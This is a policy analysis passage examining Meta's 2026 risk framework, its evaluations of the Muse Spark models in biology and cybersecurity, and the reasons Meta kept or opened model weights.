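Meta then had to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It trained the model to refuse, added systems to discourage persistent misuse and monitored how users behaved over time. Meta AI, the assistant built on Muse Spark, refused 98% of the 501 harmful requests in BioTIER, and at least 92% under each of five standard attacks on its safeguards. These figures are far above the example minimums in the 2026 framework.

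However, they describe a product that Meta runs itself. Meta assumed that users would have no access to the weights, so it did not test what would happen if someone trained the model to be harmful. An open release would have needed a different assessment.

Meta also measured how often two older Chinese open-weight models refuse. Kimi K2.5 refused 21% of the BioTIER requests and DeepSeek-R1 refused 13%. On virology questions that specialists thought a model should decline, Meta AI refused 87% and the two Chinese models refused none, so an attacker would hardly need to remove their safeguards.

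In July, Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 high in biology again and could no longer rule out a high rating in cybersecurity. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the new version solved 92.9% on the first attempt, up from 65.4%. In realistic attacks with several stages, it succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 26% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. It trailed GPT-5.5 on all four hacking tests for which Meta reported both scores. A model can therefore reach Meta's high threshold without being the best at anything the threshold covers, which was impossible under a strict test of uniqueness.

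### Why the weights stayed closed

Two months after the launch, Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, linked the closed weights to risk. He told Bloomberg that early in its training Muse Spark had already shown signs of high risk, above all in biology. According to telecomlive's summary in *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*, his position was that Meta could not safely contain these risks in an open release.

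This fits the assessment, because a model that was high-risk before safeguards, and whose safeguards depended partly on monitoring its users, would have been hard to publish under the 2026 framework. It also fits Mark Zuckerberg's July 2025 statement, reported by Fortune, that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

But Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the model to itself. It had spent heavily on the laboratory that built Muse Spark and, according to Fortune (2026), wanted the Muse family to power a better assistant across Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses. Publishing the weights would have given competitors the same model. Wang later said Meta usually keeps its most advanced technology closed for both security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026).

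Meta's safety report doesn't settle why Meta kept the weights closed, because it starts from the closed release. It explains why Meta thought Muse Spark was safe enough to offer through Meta AI, but it doesn't describe Meta abandoning a plan to publish the weights after seeing the results. Risk was probably a real reason, since Wang said the warning signs appeared early in training. But commercial reasons alone might have kept the weights closed, even if no test had found a problem.

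### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists uses such as coding and running software agents on a local machine. Meta does not appear to have published a risk rating for the model, and may not have needed one, because the 2026 framework covers frontier models and a model this small might not qualify.

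If so, model size is partly substituting for a safety assessment. That is usually reasonable, because small models know less. But a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and some of the large model's dangerous abilities may carry over. A rating would have shown how much of Muse Spark's knowledge of biology Glimmer had kept.

On the same day, Meta announced that it would publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark itself within weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. Meta released Muse Spark Open 66 days later, on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta said the model met the release thresholds in the company's newest framework.

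The puzzle is how a version of a model that was high-risk in biology in April, and whose successor was high-risk in July, could pass in October with weights that anyone can retrain. There are several possible answers:

- Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge from the open version, so that retraining could not easily bring it back.
- It may have counted the extra safety training as a sufficient safeguard, although users can undo such training.
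- It may have changed the thresholds in the new framework.
- It may have compared the model with open-weight models that were already public, and found that it added little.

The first would actually reduce risk. The second would be a weak reason to release a high-risk model, and the last would bring back the moving baseline that Meta partly abandoned in April. Meta mentioned the extra training in its announcement but did not explain how much it relied on that training.

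Meta put detailed results in Muse Spark Open's model card and said that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". It had also published the safety report for Muse Spark 20 days after that model's launch. The delay matters more for Muse Spark Open, because people will already have copies of the model by the time outside experts can check the full report.

Wang's rule of thumb about advanced technology may explain the timing better than any threshold. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a new series that the company called its most capable yet. Meta kept the new series' weights closed and published the older model's three days later. A company worried mainly about competition would do this, since the older model was no longer its best product. A company worried mainly about marginal risk would do the same, since other developers had had six months to publish models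 as good as the original Muse Spark.

### Chinese models already available

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the US, which didn't rule out stronger models from China. One of those, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, was probably better at hacking. It scored just below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, while Muse Spark 1.1 had been well behind GPT-5.5 on Meta's own tests. Unless Muse Spark Open was much better at hacking than version 1.1, an attacker who wanted the strongest open-weight model for hacking would have chosen GLM-5.3. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tests are different.

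The evidence on biology is less clear. In April, Muse Spark beat Kimi K2.5 on all five tests in the first table, though by only 2 points on human pathogens. Kimi was ahead on two of five harder tasks that required specialist software. Model A, whose country of origin Meta did not disclose, matched Muse Spark on the tasks closest to a real attack. Moonshot and others then had six months to improve their models. By October, Muse Spark Open was probably not far ahead of every other open-weight model in biology, but these results are too old to rule out a smaller lead.

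A model that is no stronger than its rivals may still be easier to use. Meta advertised Muse Spark Open as the first model in its class to run on a desktop, using two Apple computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. At one byte per parameter, its 816 billion parameters need 816 gigabytes, so the model fits. When it runs on a machine at home, no hosting company can see what the user is doing or close the account. The extra danger may be small, because the computers are expensive and other developers could adapt their models in the same way, but a test of dangerous knowledge would not detect it.

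Meta also recommended software for training the model further, although the same process can remove the safety training that Meta had added.

### Has a threshold ever kept weights private?

No developer appears to have announced that it planned to publish a model's weights but withheld them because it found the model had crossed a threshold. Meta has not announced that any model reached its critical tier under either version of the framework. The closest case is Muse Spark, which Meta rated high and kept closed, later giving risk as a reason. But Meta never published a decision connecting the rating, the closed weights and that reason, and it released an open version about six months later.

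Closed models that cross a threshold don't provide the missing evidence. When OpenAI rated Astra at its Critical level for hacking, for example, it was deciding how to protect a model that it sells as a service, so we can't tell from the rating what it would have done if it had intended to publish the weights.

Four open-weight releases have gone ahead without tripping a threshold, but they don't show how often thresholds block a release, because a list of releases omits any model a company held back. To find out, outsiders would need to know how many models companies considered publishing, which companies rarely disclose. In September, Meta would not say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). If it had decided against this because of a risk rating, outsiders would have had no way to know.

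Even if those four had been the only candidates, they would be too few to support a firm conclusion. If a rule blocks each candidate independently with probability *p*, the chance that it blocks none of four is (1 − *p*)⁴, which is still 5% when *p* is about 0.53. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record would therefore be compatible with a rule that blocks half of all candidates, and also with one that never blocks any.

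At least three explanations fit the lack of an announced refusal. The models may have been safe enough to publish, the thresholds may have been out of reach, or companies may have kept their refusals private. Suppose an observer starts by thinking all three equally likely. If the chance of seeing no announced refusal is 95% under the first, 100% under the second and 95% under the third, the observer should afterwards give the second explanation a probability of

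1 / (0.95 + 1 + 0.95) ≈ 34%

compared with 33% before. The silence is worth almost nothing as evidence, for either Meta's critics or its defenders.

Published test results are stronger evidence. Llama 4's low biology scores support the view that it was safe enough to release. Muse Spark's rating shows that a model can reach the high threshold in the 2026 framework, and that Meta will say so when one does. Muse Spark's tie with Model A supports critics of the older rule. Muse Spark worried Meta's own testers, yet it would not have met the "uniquely enable" standard while a model that matched it was available to download.

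To show which of the remaining explanations for Muse Spark Open is right, Meta would have to publish the model's rating before safeguards, its scores after an expert tried to retrain it, and the names of the other models Meta compared it with. If the retrained model scored far below Muse Spark in biology, the release would look safe. If it scored about the same, Meta would have released a model that it had rated high-risk six months earlier, and readers could judge Meta's reasons.
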